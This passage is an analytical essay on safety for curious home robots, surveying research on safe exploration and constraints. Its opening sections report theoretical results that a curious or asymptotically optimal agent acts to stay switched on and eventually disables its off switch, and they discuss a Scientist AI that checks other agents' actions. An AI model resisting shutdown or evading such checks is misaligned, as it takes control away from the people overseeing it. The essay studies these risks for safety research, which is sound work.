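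They also prove that this agent avoids traps it can't escape. Its objective doesn't include survival, but a trapped agent has little left to learn. Being switched off is such a trap for the agent, so the purest form of curiosity gives it a reason to stay on.

That reason weakens as the agent learns. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent whose initial uncertainty is finite can gain only a finite amount of information. If 100 bits remain to be learned and there is a 20% chance that people will stop the agent, evading them raises its expected information gain by at most 20 bits. When 5 bits remain, the same chance of being stopped makes the increase at most 1 bit.

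Cohen and colleagues' main result concerns a different kind of agent, one that seeks reward and explores to find it. Such an agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. This standard is modest in that an agent at the bottom of a pit meets it by doing the best it can there. Yet they prove that an agent guaranteed to meet it will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

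Incapacitated here means that the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. For an agent in the real world, this implies a great loss of ability, because ordinary objects can provide such opportunities. Cohen and colleagues mention that psychiatric hospitals treat even a pen as a possible means of self-harm.

The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximum reward for ever. It then goes roughly as follows:

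1. Suppose the robot climbs over the balcony rail three times and then never again.
2. Some computable world matches everything the robot has experienced so far, but gives maximum reward for ever after a fourth climb.
3. The robot can't tell which world it is in. If it never climbs again, it fails to become optimal in the world with the reward.
4. An asymptotically optimal robot therefore has to keep trying, and the same reasoning applies to everything else it could do.
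5. If each climb has at least a 1% chance of destroying it, the robot survives 100 climbs with a probability of at most 37%, and 500 climbs with a probability of at most 0.7%. The probability of surviving for ever is zero.

The theorem covers any event, not only destruction. For example, an asymptotically optimal robot will at some point disable its off switch, unless it loses the opportunity first. It can do this without planning to protect its future rewards, just by trying everything. To control such a robot, people would have to remove the opportunity, which is LeCun's point about sandboxes.

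The theorem gives no timescale, and no practical robot is asymptotically optimal, so it doesn't show that every curious robot destroys itself. An agent can also decide against taking a risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives either 0 for ever, or 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. Trying the uncertain action at the start has an expected value of at least 0.5875, so the agent should explore. If it has tried the action at step 100 and received 0, the probability that the action will never give a reward is at least 102/103. Another try then has an expected value of less than 0.46, so the agent stops trying it.

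An agent that stops exploring may never find something good. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let them fly, and was bothered that there was no safe way to find out. A home robot should also leave some questions unanswered because testing them is unsafe. It therefore needs a reason to stop exploring that is stronger than its curiosity, or a person who decides what is safe to try.

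### A capable system without lasting drives

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding the problem by building a *Scientist AI* instead of an agent. It would explain the world without acting in it to achieve goals. One component would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would represent uncertainty explicitly.

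This design keeps the perception and world model modules of LeCun's architecture but drops the intrinsic cost module and the actor. If someone asked it how likely the resident is to switch the robot off tomorrow, it would give a probability. It would have nothing to gain by changing that probability, because no future is better or worse for the system.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose the home robot proposes to lock the kitchen door, and the Scientist AI estimates a 3% chance of serious harm. If the designers have set the limit at 1%, their software blocks the action. The robot may still have a reason to evade the resident, but its plan would also have to pass a check by a system that doesn't share its drives.

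A Scientist AI can't fetch a mug, charge itself or help someone who has fallen. People, or an agent they trust, have to carry out its advice, which is slow and sometimes impossible. Companies that want autonomous workers would still have a commercial reason to build agents.

A Scientist AI also gives up curiosity as a way of collecting data. Byrnes thinks capable AI may depend on curiosity, but Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in a game from recordings alone, so a system can learn a lot without exploring for itself. Those recordings came from human players, though, who had explored the game. Recordings from other homes would not show what is in this resident's cupboards, so a Scientist AI would have to ask someone to open them.

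Keeping such a system free of goals could be difficult in practice. A programmer could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably keep a robot's battery full and send each answer to the robot's motors. The combination would be an agent with a lasting drive, even though the system answering the questions had none.

Designers who need a robot that acts could instead give it only tasks that end. In the 2019 debate, LeCun pointed out that a robot sent for coffee has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the cup. The instrumental argument still applies during the task, but if the coffee is worth 5 and there is a 20% chance that the resident will cancel the errand, evading cancellation gains the robot only 1 on average. A curiosity drive that the manufacturer uses in test flats and then removes fits this approach, provided that the final policy hasn't kept the habit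 of exploring.

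## Costs, budgets and hard limits

Designers can restrain a home robot without removing its lasting drive, provided the robot can measure or predict the harm it might do. For example, a force sensor can detect a collision, and a camera can show a broken plate.

When harm is measurable, designers have four main options. They can subtract a penalty for harm from the drive's reward, set a budget for expected harm, set a limit for every plan or predicted state, or add a filter that replaces unsafe actions just before the robot carries them out. These options can lead to different behaviour even if the robot predicts every harm correctly.

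### Penalties

Suppose a curious robot has three plans to choose from: looking through a drawer of tea towels (A), a cupboard of mugs (B) or a high shelf of heavy dishes (C). Expected harm is the chance of an accident, such as a dish falling on the resident's foot, and the designers will accept at most 0.03. Each plan's score is reward − λ × expected harm, where λ is the penalty rate.

| Plan | Drive reward | Expected harm | Score at λ = 100 | Score at λ = 200 | Score at λ = 250 |
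|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 13 | 0.02 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| C | 30 | 0.10 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

B is the best single plan within the limit, but no fixed penalty λ selects it. B beats A only if λ is below 150, and beats C only if λ is above 212.5. The robot picks C if λ is below 200 and A if λ is above 200.

This happens because a mixture of A and C does better than B. A robot that chose A four times out of five and C once would average a reward of 14 with an expected harm of 0.02, compared with B's 13 for the same harm. The mixture therefore scores higher than B at any penalty rate, so at least one of A and C must too. The weighted sum of drives in LeCun's 2022 design had the same problem with the route past an unfamiliar shelf. The problem doesn't arise for every set of plans. If C's reward were 20, for example, B would score highest at any penalty rate between 87.5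 and 150.

### A budget on expected harm

The standard way to write a budget is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. The agent looks for a policy π that solves

maximise J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

subject to J_c(π) = E[ c₀ + γ_c c₁ + γ_c² c₂ + … ] ≤ d

Here J(π) is the usual discounted reward, cₜ is the harm at step t, γ_c is the discount factor for harm, and d is the budget. Most algorithms turn this into a penalty that adjusts itself. They maximise the *Lagrangian*, J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), and after each round of training they update the penalty rate λ, called the Lagrange multiplier:

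λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d))

Most training uses a small positive step size α, but 100 is convenient for the three plans. With λ at 0, the robot chooses C, whose harm is 0.07 over the budget, so λ rises by 7. This repeats until λ passes 200. The robot then switches to A, whose harm is 0.03 under the budget, so λ falls by 3. After that, λ stays around 200, and the robot chooses C three times for every seven times it chooses A.

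The exact solution of the CMDP has the same ratio. It chooses A with 70% probability and C with 30%, which gives an average reward of 16 and an expected harm of exactly 0.03. However, a policy saved during the swings between A and C might choose C every time. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) mentions a refinement borrowed from engineering controllers to damp such swings.

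The lottery meets the budget even though it chooses C, the most harmful plan, three times in ten. When it does, the resident faces a 10% chance of an accident, more than three times the risk the designers accepted. Over 100 afternoons we would expect three accidents, as we would from a plan with a 3% risk every time. The average may be all that matters if an accident means a chipped plate, but a resident who might break a foot has good reason to object to C on the day the robot picks it.

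A budget on expected harm limits the average harm over many runs, if the robot's estimates of harm are correct. It doesn't limit the risk of any one plan, or how bad an accident can be. A 3% chance of a harm of 1 uses as much of the budget as a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 30,000.

Discounting can also make a risky plan look acceptable. If γ_c is 0.997 and the robot makes ten decisions a second, a harm one minute away counts for 16.5% of its size. Plan C's risk of 0.10 would then count as 0.0165, so the robot could choose C every time and still meet the budget, provided any fall of the dish came a minute after the choice.

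### Limits on plans and states

A planner can instead discard every plan whose predicted harm is above 0.03 and choose the most rewarding of the rest. This rule selects B. It also rules out the lottery, because it always discards C.

A limit on each predicted state can be stricter or looser than a limit on the whole plan. In his 2024 lecture slides, LeCun mentions planning for either the worst case or the average case. If the robot rejects any plan that could lead to an accident in some predicted future, only plan A passes. If the designers instead allow a 0.005 chance of an accident at each step, plan B fails if all its risk comes from lifting one mug. Plan C passes if it has 100 steps with a risk of 0.001 each, even though its total risk is five times B's.

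Short plans create a similar loophole. Latyshev and colleagues used a planner that looks three steps ahead. They point out that a limit of one violation per plan would still allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

| Rule | Choice | Drive reward | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty rate of 100 | C | 30 | 0.10 |
| Penalty rate of 250 | A | 10 | 0 |
| Budget of 0.03 on average harm | A 70%, C 30% | 16 | 0.03 |
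| Limit of 0.03 on each plan | B | 13 | 0.02 |
| No accident in any predicted future | A | 10 | 0 |

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) distinguishes *invariant goals*, which an agent must always respect, from *transient goals*, which it can complete and set aside. Avoiding collisions is an invariant goal, while charging a battery to 80% is a transient one. Sifakis adds that invariant goals don't ensure progress. A robot with a strict limit and little else to do could keep looking through the tea towels indefinitely without breaking that limit.

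Sometimes no plan meets the limit. If a heavy dish is already slipping from the robot's hand, every option carries some risk. The robot should choose the least harmful one, but the limit then no longer guarantees anything.

### Filters

A filter checks each action after the policy or planner has chosen it. One common type uses a *control barrier function*, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe. For example, h could be the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest glass, minus a small margin. The filter allows an action only if

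hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − α)hₜ

where α, in this formula, is the largest fraction of the remaining distance that the robot may use up in one step. Suppose h is 10 cm and α is 0.2. If the policy proposes moving the hand 5 cm towards the glass, the filter substitutes the closest permitted action, a movement of 2 cm. The next step can be at most 1.6 cm. The hand slows down as it approaches and never uses up the whole distance, provided the measurements are accurate and the glass stays still.

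The filter doesn't use the drive's reward, so a glass gets the same protection however interesting the robot finds it. But this filter needs the exact positions of objects. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on training robot arms, describes the necessary geometric models and camera calibration as impractical for robots in open-ended surroundings. A filter also needs a safe action to substitute. A wheeled robot can usually stop, but stopping doesn't help when a dish is slipping.

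### Are LeCun's guardrails costs or constraints?

LeCun's guardrail objectives apply to every predicted state of a plan, as a limit on each state would, but it is less clear how strictly they bind. The 2024 slides define them as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and the planner looks for actions that minimise all the objectives together. In *World Models*, the slides for an April 2026 lecture, LeCun (2026) writes that the agent accomplishes its task "subject to safety guardrails" and that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints". Mathematicians use "subject to" to introduce a constraint, but the diagram still labels the guardrails as costs.

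These are two different problems:

- Cost: minimise T + w·[G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_H)]
- Constraint: minimise T, subject to G(sₜ) ≤ g at every step t

Here T is the total cost from the task and the drives, G is the guardrail's score for a predicted state, w is the weight on G, g is a limit, and H is the length of the plan. In the cost version, the guardrail is a penalty, so a large enough reduction in T can outweigh it.

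Making the guardrail immutable doesn't prevent this if other weights can change. Suppose the guardrail's weight is equivalent to a penalty rate of 250, which makes the robot choose A. If the configurator then triples the weight on curiosity, the rewards become 30, 39 and 90. C now scores 65 after the penalty and A scores 30, so the robot goes to the high shelf even though the guardrail hasn't changed. A limit of 0.03 on each plan would still exclude C.

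A large weight can act as a constraint if the designers know the most a drive could gain. If no plan can score over 20 more than the harmless one, a penalty rate of 667 excludes every plan with a harm above 0.03. But it also excludes B, which the designers would have allowed. An infinite weight would make any plan with any predicted risk infinitely bad, so the planner couldn't rank the plans if they all had some risk. It also wouldn't suit LeCun's preferred planning method, which relies on costs that change smoothly.

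LeCun wants agents that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and guardrails let the robot reject a harmful plan before acting on it. He told an audience at Brown that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). That is a good argument for having a world model. But to make the agent safe by design, the designers must also either enforce the guardrails as true constraints or show that the guardrails' weights are always high enough. Either option works only if the guardrails interpret the predicted states correctly.

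### Constrained planning in simulation

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, cite LeCun's cost module as a forerunner but keep harm separate from reward. They extended DreamerV3 so that its world model predicts a reward and a cost for each latent state, with a critic for each. One version of the agent plans as it acts:

1. It samples many action sequences and predicts the reward and cost of each.
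2. If enough sequences are below the cost limit, it discards the others and ranks these by reward.
3. If too few are below the limit, it ranks all the sequences by lowest cost.
4. It samples new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process, then carries out the first action of a resulting plan.

Another version uses a Lagrange multiplier and trains a policy on imagined trajectories of 15 steps. Huang and colleagues tested the agents on five tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulations in which robots have to reach places or push objects without hitting obstacles. The agents received only images and trained for two million steps. The policy version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe world-model agent, with 94.3% less cost. The robots started in places where standing still incurred no cost, so the hard part was keeping costs low while doing the task.

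The tests also included a planner that used a perfect simulator instead of a learned world model. It had trouble avoiding collisions when there were many obstacles or the obstacles moved. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its short horizon and its lack of a cost critic. A limit on predicted states can't rule out a collision that happens after the prediction ends.

Latyshev and colleagues developed SPOWL, a method that switches between planning and a trained policy. A Lagrangian method trains the policy towards very low cost. The planner then looks three steps ahead for a plan with at least as much reward as the policy's imagined trajectories and no more cost. Before each action, the agent uses its critics to compare the planned action with the policy's action, and takes the planned one only if it is at least as good on both reward and cost.

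The planner uses a moving threshold because fixed ones worked badly. Low thresholds stopped the agent from exploring, so it learned very little, and higher ones led to many more violations. The moving threshold is only relative, though, so if the policy's own trajectories have a predicted cost of 8, the planner can choose a plan whose predicted cost is also 8.

The table gives the average reward and cost per episode after five million steps. TD-MPC2 is a world-model agent with no safety constraint.

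| Task | SPOWL: reward, cost | TD-MPC2: reward, cost | SafeDreamer: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot reaches a goal | 26.9, 1.5 | 27.5, 52.3 | 12.0, 10.3 |
| Same, with more obstacles | 13.7, 4.8 | 27.4, 179.0 | 5.2, 0 |
| Simple robot presses buttons | 10.0, 5.4 | 33.4, 103.3 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| Four-legged robot reaches a goal | 19.0, 0.3 | 27.9, 72.6 | 1.1, 0 |

In the first task, SPOWL avoided nearly all the cost and gave up almost no reward. In the two middle rows, it gave up at least half the reward for safety. SafeDreamer did much worse here than in its own paper, where it matched DreamerV3's reward on the first task with nearly zero cost. Latyshev and colleagues gave every agent numerical sensor readings instead of images, which may explain part of the gap.

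Dynamic switching between planning and the policy generally did better than either alone, and over 60% of the actions came from planning. But the final scores don't include the harm done during training. In the first task, SPOWL's cost averaged 0.0133 per step, or about 66,500 units over five million steps, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in a home.

### Safety training for a robot arm

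*SafeDojo* applies a budget to a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The robot does all its trial and error inside a world model that predicts video, trying 16 imagined trajectories for each situation. One network scores the predicted frames for task success, and another estimates the chance of touching an obstacle at each step. A Lagrange multiplier balances task success against the risk of contact.

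The researchers trained these networks on simulated recordings, half of which contained collisions, so the real robot didn't have to hit anything to provide examples of danger. The first three columns of results below come from 16 simulated tasks with an obstacle near the object the arm had to move. The collision-free figures are averages of the results for each task. The last column covers 50 trials per method with real arms, ten on each of five tasks.

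| Method | Finished the task | Finished without a collision | No collision, finished or not | Real arms: finished without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, trained on safe demonstrations | 52.1% | 39.0% | 63.9% | 10% |
| AEGIS: barrier-function filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% | 16% |
| WMPO: world model, task reward only | 60.6% | 44.9% | 64.4% | 18% |
| SafeVLA: budget, no world model | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% | 36% |
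| SafeDojo: budget and world model | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% | 70% |

SafeDojo was best at finishing tasks safely, and its lead with real arms is large even allowing for the small sample of 50 trials. But the filter prevented more collisions in simulation, mostly by leaving tasks unfinished. SafeDojo is the better choice if the obstacle is a cardboard box, but if it is the resident's hand, an arm that often gives up might be preferable to one that makes contact in 27% of episodes.

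SafeDojo's advantage also shrank in a second set of simulated layouts, where the obstacle was further away but in the arm's path. None of the methods had trained on these layouts. SafeDojo finished 49.6% of episodes safely and SafeVLA 49.5%.

The budget permits some collisions. SafeDojo defines a trajectory's cost as the average predicted chance of contact over its 16 riskiest steps, and sets a budget of 0.2. If the predicted chance of contact is 1 for three steps and 0 for the rest, the cost is 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within the budget. On one task that the researchers examined closely, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, yet the arm still touched the obstacle in 28% of test episodes. The researchers acknowledge that meeting the budget in imagined trajectories doesn't show that the robot meets the original constraint when deployed.

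An adaptive multiplier didn't remove the need to choose a good penalty either. On the same task, the safe success rate was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training had only 20 to 100 updates, so the multiplier had little time to correct a poor starting value.

### Restraining a drive instead of a task

Nearly all this work constrains agents doing assigned tasks, such as reaching a goal or putting a bowl on a plate. Metoyer's penalty for resetting an agent's needs is one of the few constraints on a drive, and it targets tampering rather than physical harm. A drive makes the designers' job harder in at least two ways.

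A budget per episode has a clear meaning for a task that ends, but a curiosity drive can operate every day for years. If a robot has an independent 3% chance of an accident each day, the chance of at least one accident in 100 days is 95%. A budget of 0.03 for ten years would allow less than one accident per 100,000 days. Sifakis says safety-critical systems require a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, or roughly a 0.09% chance of failure over ten years of continuous operation. None of the experiments above came close to testing for a rate that low.

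The penalty rate needed to restrain curiosity also changes as the robot learns. If everything in the kitchen becomes a tenth as interesting, a rate just above 20 is enough to keep the robot away from the high shelf. If the resident then fills the kitchen with new things, the rate may have to be above 200 again. A Lagrange multiplier would adjust, but only after the robot had exceeded its harm budget for a while. A limit on each plan needs no adjustment, but it does require reliable predictions of harm, even in cupboards the robot has never opened.

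## Exploring when the dangers are not yet known

A curious robot seeks out places where its world model is uncertain, which are also where its predictions of harm are least reliable. The home robot has opened many cupboards of mugs and can predict fairly well what will happen when it opens another. It is more curious about a cabinet of thin glasses, but it has almost no data on how easily they break. Mantiuk and colleagues' information-seeking agent kept dying this way in the lava beside the ice.

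Suppose the robot's world model predicts a 2% chance of breaking something in the cabinet, plus or minus 5 percentage points, and the designers' limit is 3%. A robot that plans using the average prediction opens the cabinet, because 2% is below the limit. But the true chance could be as high as 7%, so a robot that plans using the upper end of the range leaves the door shut. It can still look at the glasses from a metre away. If that narrows the range to 2% plus or minus 0.8 points, the upper end is 2.8% and the robot may open the door.

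Narrowing the range can take many observations. If the margin shrinks with the square root of their number, as it does for a simple average, cutting it from 5 points to 1 takes 25 times as much data. The extra data may also show that the true chance is 4%, in which case the door stays shut permanently.

### Optimism about information, pessimism about harm

Most methods with safety guarantees follow roughly these steps:

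1. Start with at least one policy that the designers know is safe, such as driving slowly round the hall with the arm folded.
2. Learn a probabilistic world model, which gives a range with each prediction. Every model that fits within these ranges counts as plausible.
3. For each candidate policy, find the highest expected harm under any plausible model. Discard the policy if this is above the limit.
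4. From the remaining policies, choose the one that promises to teach the robot most.
5. Carry it out, update the model and repeat. As the ranges narrow, more policies pass step 3.

Step 3 is pessimistic about harm and step 4 is optimistic about information. The home robot might compare three plans like this:

| Plan | Uncertainty explored | Predicted harm | Worst plausible harm | Within the 3% limit? |
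|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen the mug cupboard | 0.1 | 1% ± 0.2 | 1.2% | Yes |
| Look at the glasses from a metre away | 0.6 | 0.5% ± 1 | 1.5% | Yes |
| Open the glass cabinet | 1.0 | 2% ± 5 | 7% | No |

A robot driven only by curiosity would open the cabinet, and one that only minimised its worst-case harm would go back to the mugs. A robot that followed both rules would look at the glasses.

Curiosity is useful here even if the designers care only about a task. The best policy for the task may be outside the set that the robot can currently show to be safe. A robot that always picks the most rewarding policy in that set might never collect the data needed to show that other policies are safe.

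### ActSafe

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, turned these steps into an algorithm with a proof. During its exploration phase, the agent solves

maximise E[ ‖σ(s₀, a₀)‖ + ‖σ(s₁, a₁)‖ + … ]

subject to J_c(π, f′) ≤ d for every plausible model f′

Here σ is the model's epistemic uncertainty about what an action will do, J_c(π, f′) is the expected total harm of policy π if f′ is the correct model, and d is the harm budget, as in a CMDP. For the first line, the agent assumes the plausible world in which it would meet the most uncertainty. For the second, it checks the same policy against the plausible world in which it would do the most harm. Curiosity is a training aid here. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent drops the curiosity reward and pursues its task under the same harm limit.

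As and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, expected harm stays within the budget in every episode with high probability. They also prove that after a finite number of episodes the agent's policy is close to the best one it could reach by enlarging the safe set step by step. The number of episodes in the proof grows with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. That many episodes are enough even in the worst case, and an easy problem may need far fewer.

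The first tests used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a range of values, narrow near its data and wider further away. In ten episodes with a simulated pendulum, ActSafe never broke the speed limit. A version that planned with the average prediction broke it, as did OPAX, an exploration method with no safety limit. ActSafe's caution also led to a lower reward than either when it later had to swing the pendulum upright.

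Gaussian processes are hard to use with images, so As and colleagues also built a version with an ensemble of neural networks, whose disagreement sets both the curiosity reward and the safety margin. Because networks with random starting weights can't predict harm, every method in these tests had a warm-up of 200,000 steps with no penalty for harm. For a home robot making ten decisions a second, this would be about five and a half hours of practice, and it would need a place where it could knock things over.

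After the warm-up, ActSafe exceeded its budget much less than three earlier methods on the Safety-Gym navigation tasks, although one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. On three harder tasks where rewards were rare, it went over budget only once. The theorem doesn't cover this version, which adds a multiple of the disagreement to the predicted harm. The researchers had to tune that multiple by experiment.

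The safety limit even helped exploration in one case. ActSafe learned to balance a pole on a cart after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million. OPAX spent part of its time in situations that no safe policy would reach.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

ActSafe ignores its task while it explores, so it may perform very badly during that time. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe a method called SOOPER that explores and works at the same time. It starts with a cautious policy, which designers can train in a simulator or from recordings. Before each action, the agent checks whether

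harm so far + worst-case future harm < d

The future harm is the harm that would follow if the agent took the proposed action now and then switched to the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, the agent switches immediately.

Suppose the home robot is allowed 5 knocks against furniture in an afternoon and has used 2. The worst-case forecast for reaching behind some jars and then retreating is 2.5 more knocks. The total would be 4.5, so the robot may reach. If it had already used 3, the total would be 5.5, and it would retreat without trying. If the forecast is right, the robot always has enough knocks left to retreat.

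An agent that can fall back on a cautious policy could end up depending on it permanently. SOOPER therefore trains its exploring policy in the world model, where each imagined trajectory ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there, so it learns to avoid these takeovers whenever it can safely earn more by itself. In two of the simulated tasks, the agent called on the cautious policy less and less during training.

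SOOPER adds a bonus for uncertainty to the task reward throughout. Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall against the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. In practice, though, the agent failed to enlarge its safe region when the bonus was small and spent too much time exploring when it was large.

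The researchers trained cautious policies for five simulated tasks under slightly wrong physics, then let the agents learn under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks, and none of the other methods that did the same clearly outperformed it. The researchers then tested it on a real remote-controlled car, which made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of its cautious policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout.

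### Checking a plan in several sampled worlds

Step 3 requires searching infinitely many plausible models, which practical methods replace with an approximate safety margin. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a limited number of models at random and require each policy to stay within a slightly tightened budget in all of them. If at least one sampled model is close enough to reality, a policy that meets this requirement is also safe in reality.

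The proof can require many samples, because the chance that a sample is close enough falls exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. If the chance were 50% for one quantity, it would be 0.8% for the seven quantities that describe the race car, and the robot would need 382 samples to be 95% sure of having one that was close enough. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. They found that these were enough in their experiments, but the neural version has no guarantee.

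The method also treats curiosity as a constraint. The agent maximises its task reward, but its policy must pass through at least a certain amount of uncertainty. This constraint has no effect if the best policy for the task is already informative enough, and exploration ends when no safe policy is informative enough. The agent therefore has a clear reason to stop exploring, which a curiosity bonus with a fixed weight does not provide. A home robot with this rule would look into new places while it could still learn something substantial safely, then return to tasks such as fetching mugs.

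On the pendulum task, this agent approached the best policy sooner than ActSafe, which began with three or five episodes of pure exploration. On five simulated tasks, with 25 training runs each, the neural version earned more reward than SOOPER while staying within budget. The researchers also ran it on a real race car after training it on 25,000 recorded steps.

| Method | Test | Times average cost exceeded the budget |
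|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Simulated pendulum | None |
| ActSafe | Three image-based tasks with rare rewards | One, after an unrestricted warm-up |
| SOOPER | Five simulated tasks with changed physics | None |
| SOOPER | Real race car, five runs | None |
| Sampling-based method | Five simulated tasks, 25 runs each | None |
| Sampling-based method | Real race car, three runs | None |

A zero in this table can still include minor collisions. On the race car, cost was the energy lost in collisions, and Vignola and colleagues set a budget that allowed minor contact with the tyres. Tyres can take a gentle bump from a toy car, but a similar bump from a robot's arm might break a wine glass.

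### What the guarantees require

The three proofs share most of their assumptions, and a home meets some of them much better than others:

- The world must be smooth and keep the same rules. Small changes in an action should have small effects, and random disturbances should follow a bell curve. Slow driving on a flat floor comes close. A glass at the edge of a shelf doesn't, and neither does a resident who laughs at the robot on Monday and shouts at it on Tuesday. Wendl and colleagues did find that SOOPER stayed within budget when they disturbed its actions in ways their theory doesn't cover.
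- The uncertainty must be calibrated, so that the truth lies within the model's ranges. For Gaussian processes this follows from the other assumptions. For neural networks designers have to test it, and they can only test it on data they have.
- The robot needs a safe policy to start with. SOOPER's proof requires more: from any state, the cautious policy must lead to no more harm than the best policy would. Simply stopping fails this test once a dish is slipping.
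- The robot must be able to observe harm. A motion-capture system measured the race car's collisions. A home robot can detect broken glass but not a resident's fright or wish to be alone, so it can stay within its budget while bothering the resident every evening.
- Each episode must end with a reset. Someone can put the car back at the start, but nobody can restore a broken glass. Both Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem.

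Even when all of these hold, the guarantees limit only average harm, like any budget in a CMDP.

The safe set may also have gaps. For example, a robot might be able to cross a raised threshold at a crawl or with a run-up but tip over at speeds in between. If it begins at a crawl and increases its speed in small safe steps, it will never discover the run-up. The proofs for ActSafe and the sampling-based method guarantee only a policy that is good compared with those the robot can reach without crossing such a gap. This seems a reasonable limitation in a home, where the resident would probably prefer a slow robot to one that tips over. SOOPER's proof avoids this restriction by comparing the agent with the best safe policy overall, but it relies on the stronger assumption about the cautious policy.

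Calibration is the most worrying assumption because curiosity and caution rely on the same estimate of uncertainty. Suppose the manufacturer trained all five networks in an ensemble on plastic cups. They may all predict that a dropped cup will bounce, and predict the same just as confidently for a glass that looks like plastic. With so little disagreement, the robot won't be curious enough to investigate the glass, and if a task requires moving it, the robot will handle it like plastic, with no extra safety margin. Pessimism doesn't protect against this error because it adds caution only where the model's estimated uncertainty is high.

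Asking the resident a question carries little physical risk, and the resident could correct the mistake in a few words. None of the three methods treats asking a person as a way to reduce uncertainty. A designer could add this option, but the robot would then need a limit on how often it asks.

### Exploring freely in simulation first

Another approach is to let the agent explore where accidents do no harm. *InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) trained a driving agent in the CARLA simulator with ensemble disagreement as its only reward. The agent drove for 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours at ten decisions a second. If it crashed, the episode ended and the simulator put the car somewhere else.

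Khanzada and Kwon then froze the exploration policy and tested it on four routes in the training town and four in a new one. A drive succeeded if the car reached the end of the route without hitting anything, crossing a lane marking, leaving the road or going the wrong way. In a second test, they trained the agent for 10,000 steps with a reward for avoiding collisions, keeping its world model fixed. The comparison agent, DreamerV3, received a task reward throughout its 510,000 training steps.

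| Training reward | Exploration policy: training town | Exploration policy: new town | After practice: training town | After practice: new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 76% | 73% | 96% | 95% |
| Prediction error (Pathak's method) | 63% | 49% | 93% | 85% |
| RND | 69% | 56% | 94% | 89% |
| Task reward only (DreamerV3) | – | – | 92% | 88% |

An agent rewarded only for uncertainty learned to drive properly, probably largely because of the rules for ending an episode. A crash, a lane crossing or a long stop ended the episode and with it the agent's chance of further reward, so the agent had a reason to stay in its lane. The designers had put a good deal of information about safe driving into these rules and none into the reward.

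A robot in a home gets no such lesson by default, because it can carry on after breaking a glass and may even find the pieces interesting. Designers could end every simulated episode at the first breakage, but they would have to decide what counts as a breakage.

The advantage over task training also depends on the set-up. In the first version of Khanzada and Kwon's study, from March 2025, the car could brake and the agent received a penalty for sharp steering. DreamerV3 was better at avoiding collisions in that version, with success rates of 74% against 66% in the training town and 98% against 83% in the new one. The December version removed the brake, so the car could slow down only by coasting.

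Neither version involved a real car. Both towns came from the same simulator, which gave the agent images with roads, vehicles and other objects already labelled. A real camera provides no labels, and a system that adds them will sometimes mistake a pedestrian for part of the background. Even in the simulator, the frozen exploration policy failed on more than a quarter of its drives in the new town. Khanzada and Kwon leave the transfer to real vehicles for future work.

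Simulation and caution can work together. In tests by As and colleagues, a simulated robot explored for 300,000 steps before the researchers changed the response of its motors and the friction of the floor. Without pessimism and a solver designed to keep it within its budget, the agent sometimes exceeded that budget after the change. For SOOPER's simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues obtained cautious policies by varying the simulator's physics and adding a cost wherever the variations changed the outcome. For the home robot, designers could vary the weight and slipperiness of every glass in the simulator, and the robot would learn to be careful with movements that are safe for some glasses but not others.

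This works only for things the designers think to vary, such as the weight of a glass. If they don't anticipate that a resident might leave a pan of hot soup at the edge of the counter, the robot will first encounter that danger in the kitchen, and its world model may not even register it as uncertain.

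## Specifying a drive inside a learned representation

A battery drive only has to compare a gauge reading with a set point, but no gauge measures how a resident is doing. To make "the resident is well" the target of a drive, designers would have to find something in the robot's latent state that represents the resident's wellbeing.

This can go wrong in four ways. The designers may pick out the wrong pattern, or the pattern may shift as the robot learns. A planner may search for situations where the pattern appears but the resident is not well. The robot may also be able to produce the pattern without helping anyone.

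### Finding welfare among unlabelled numbers

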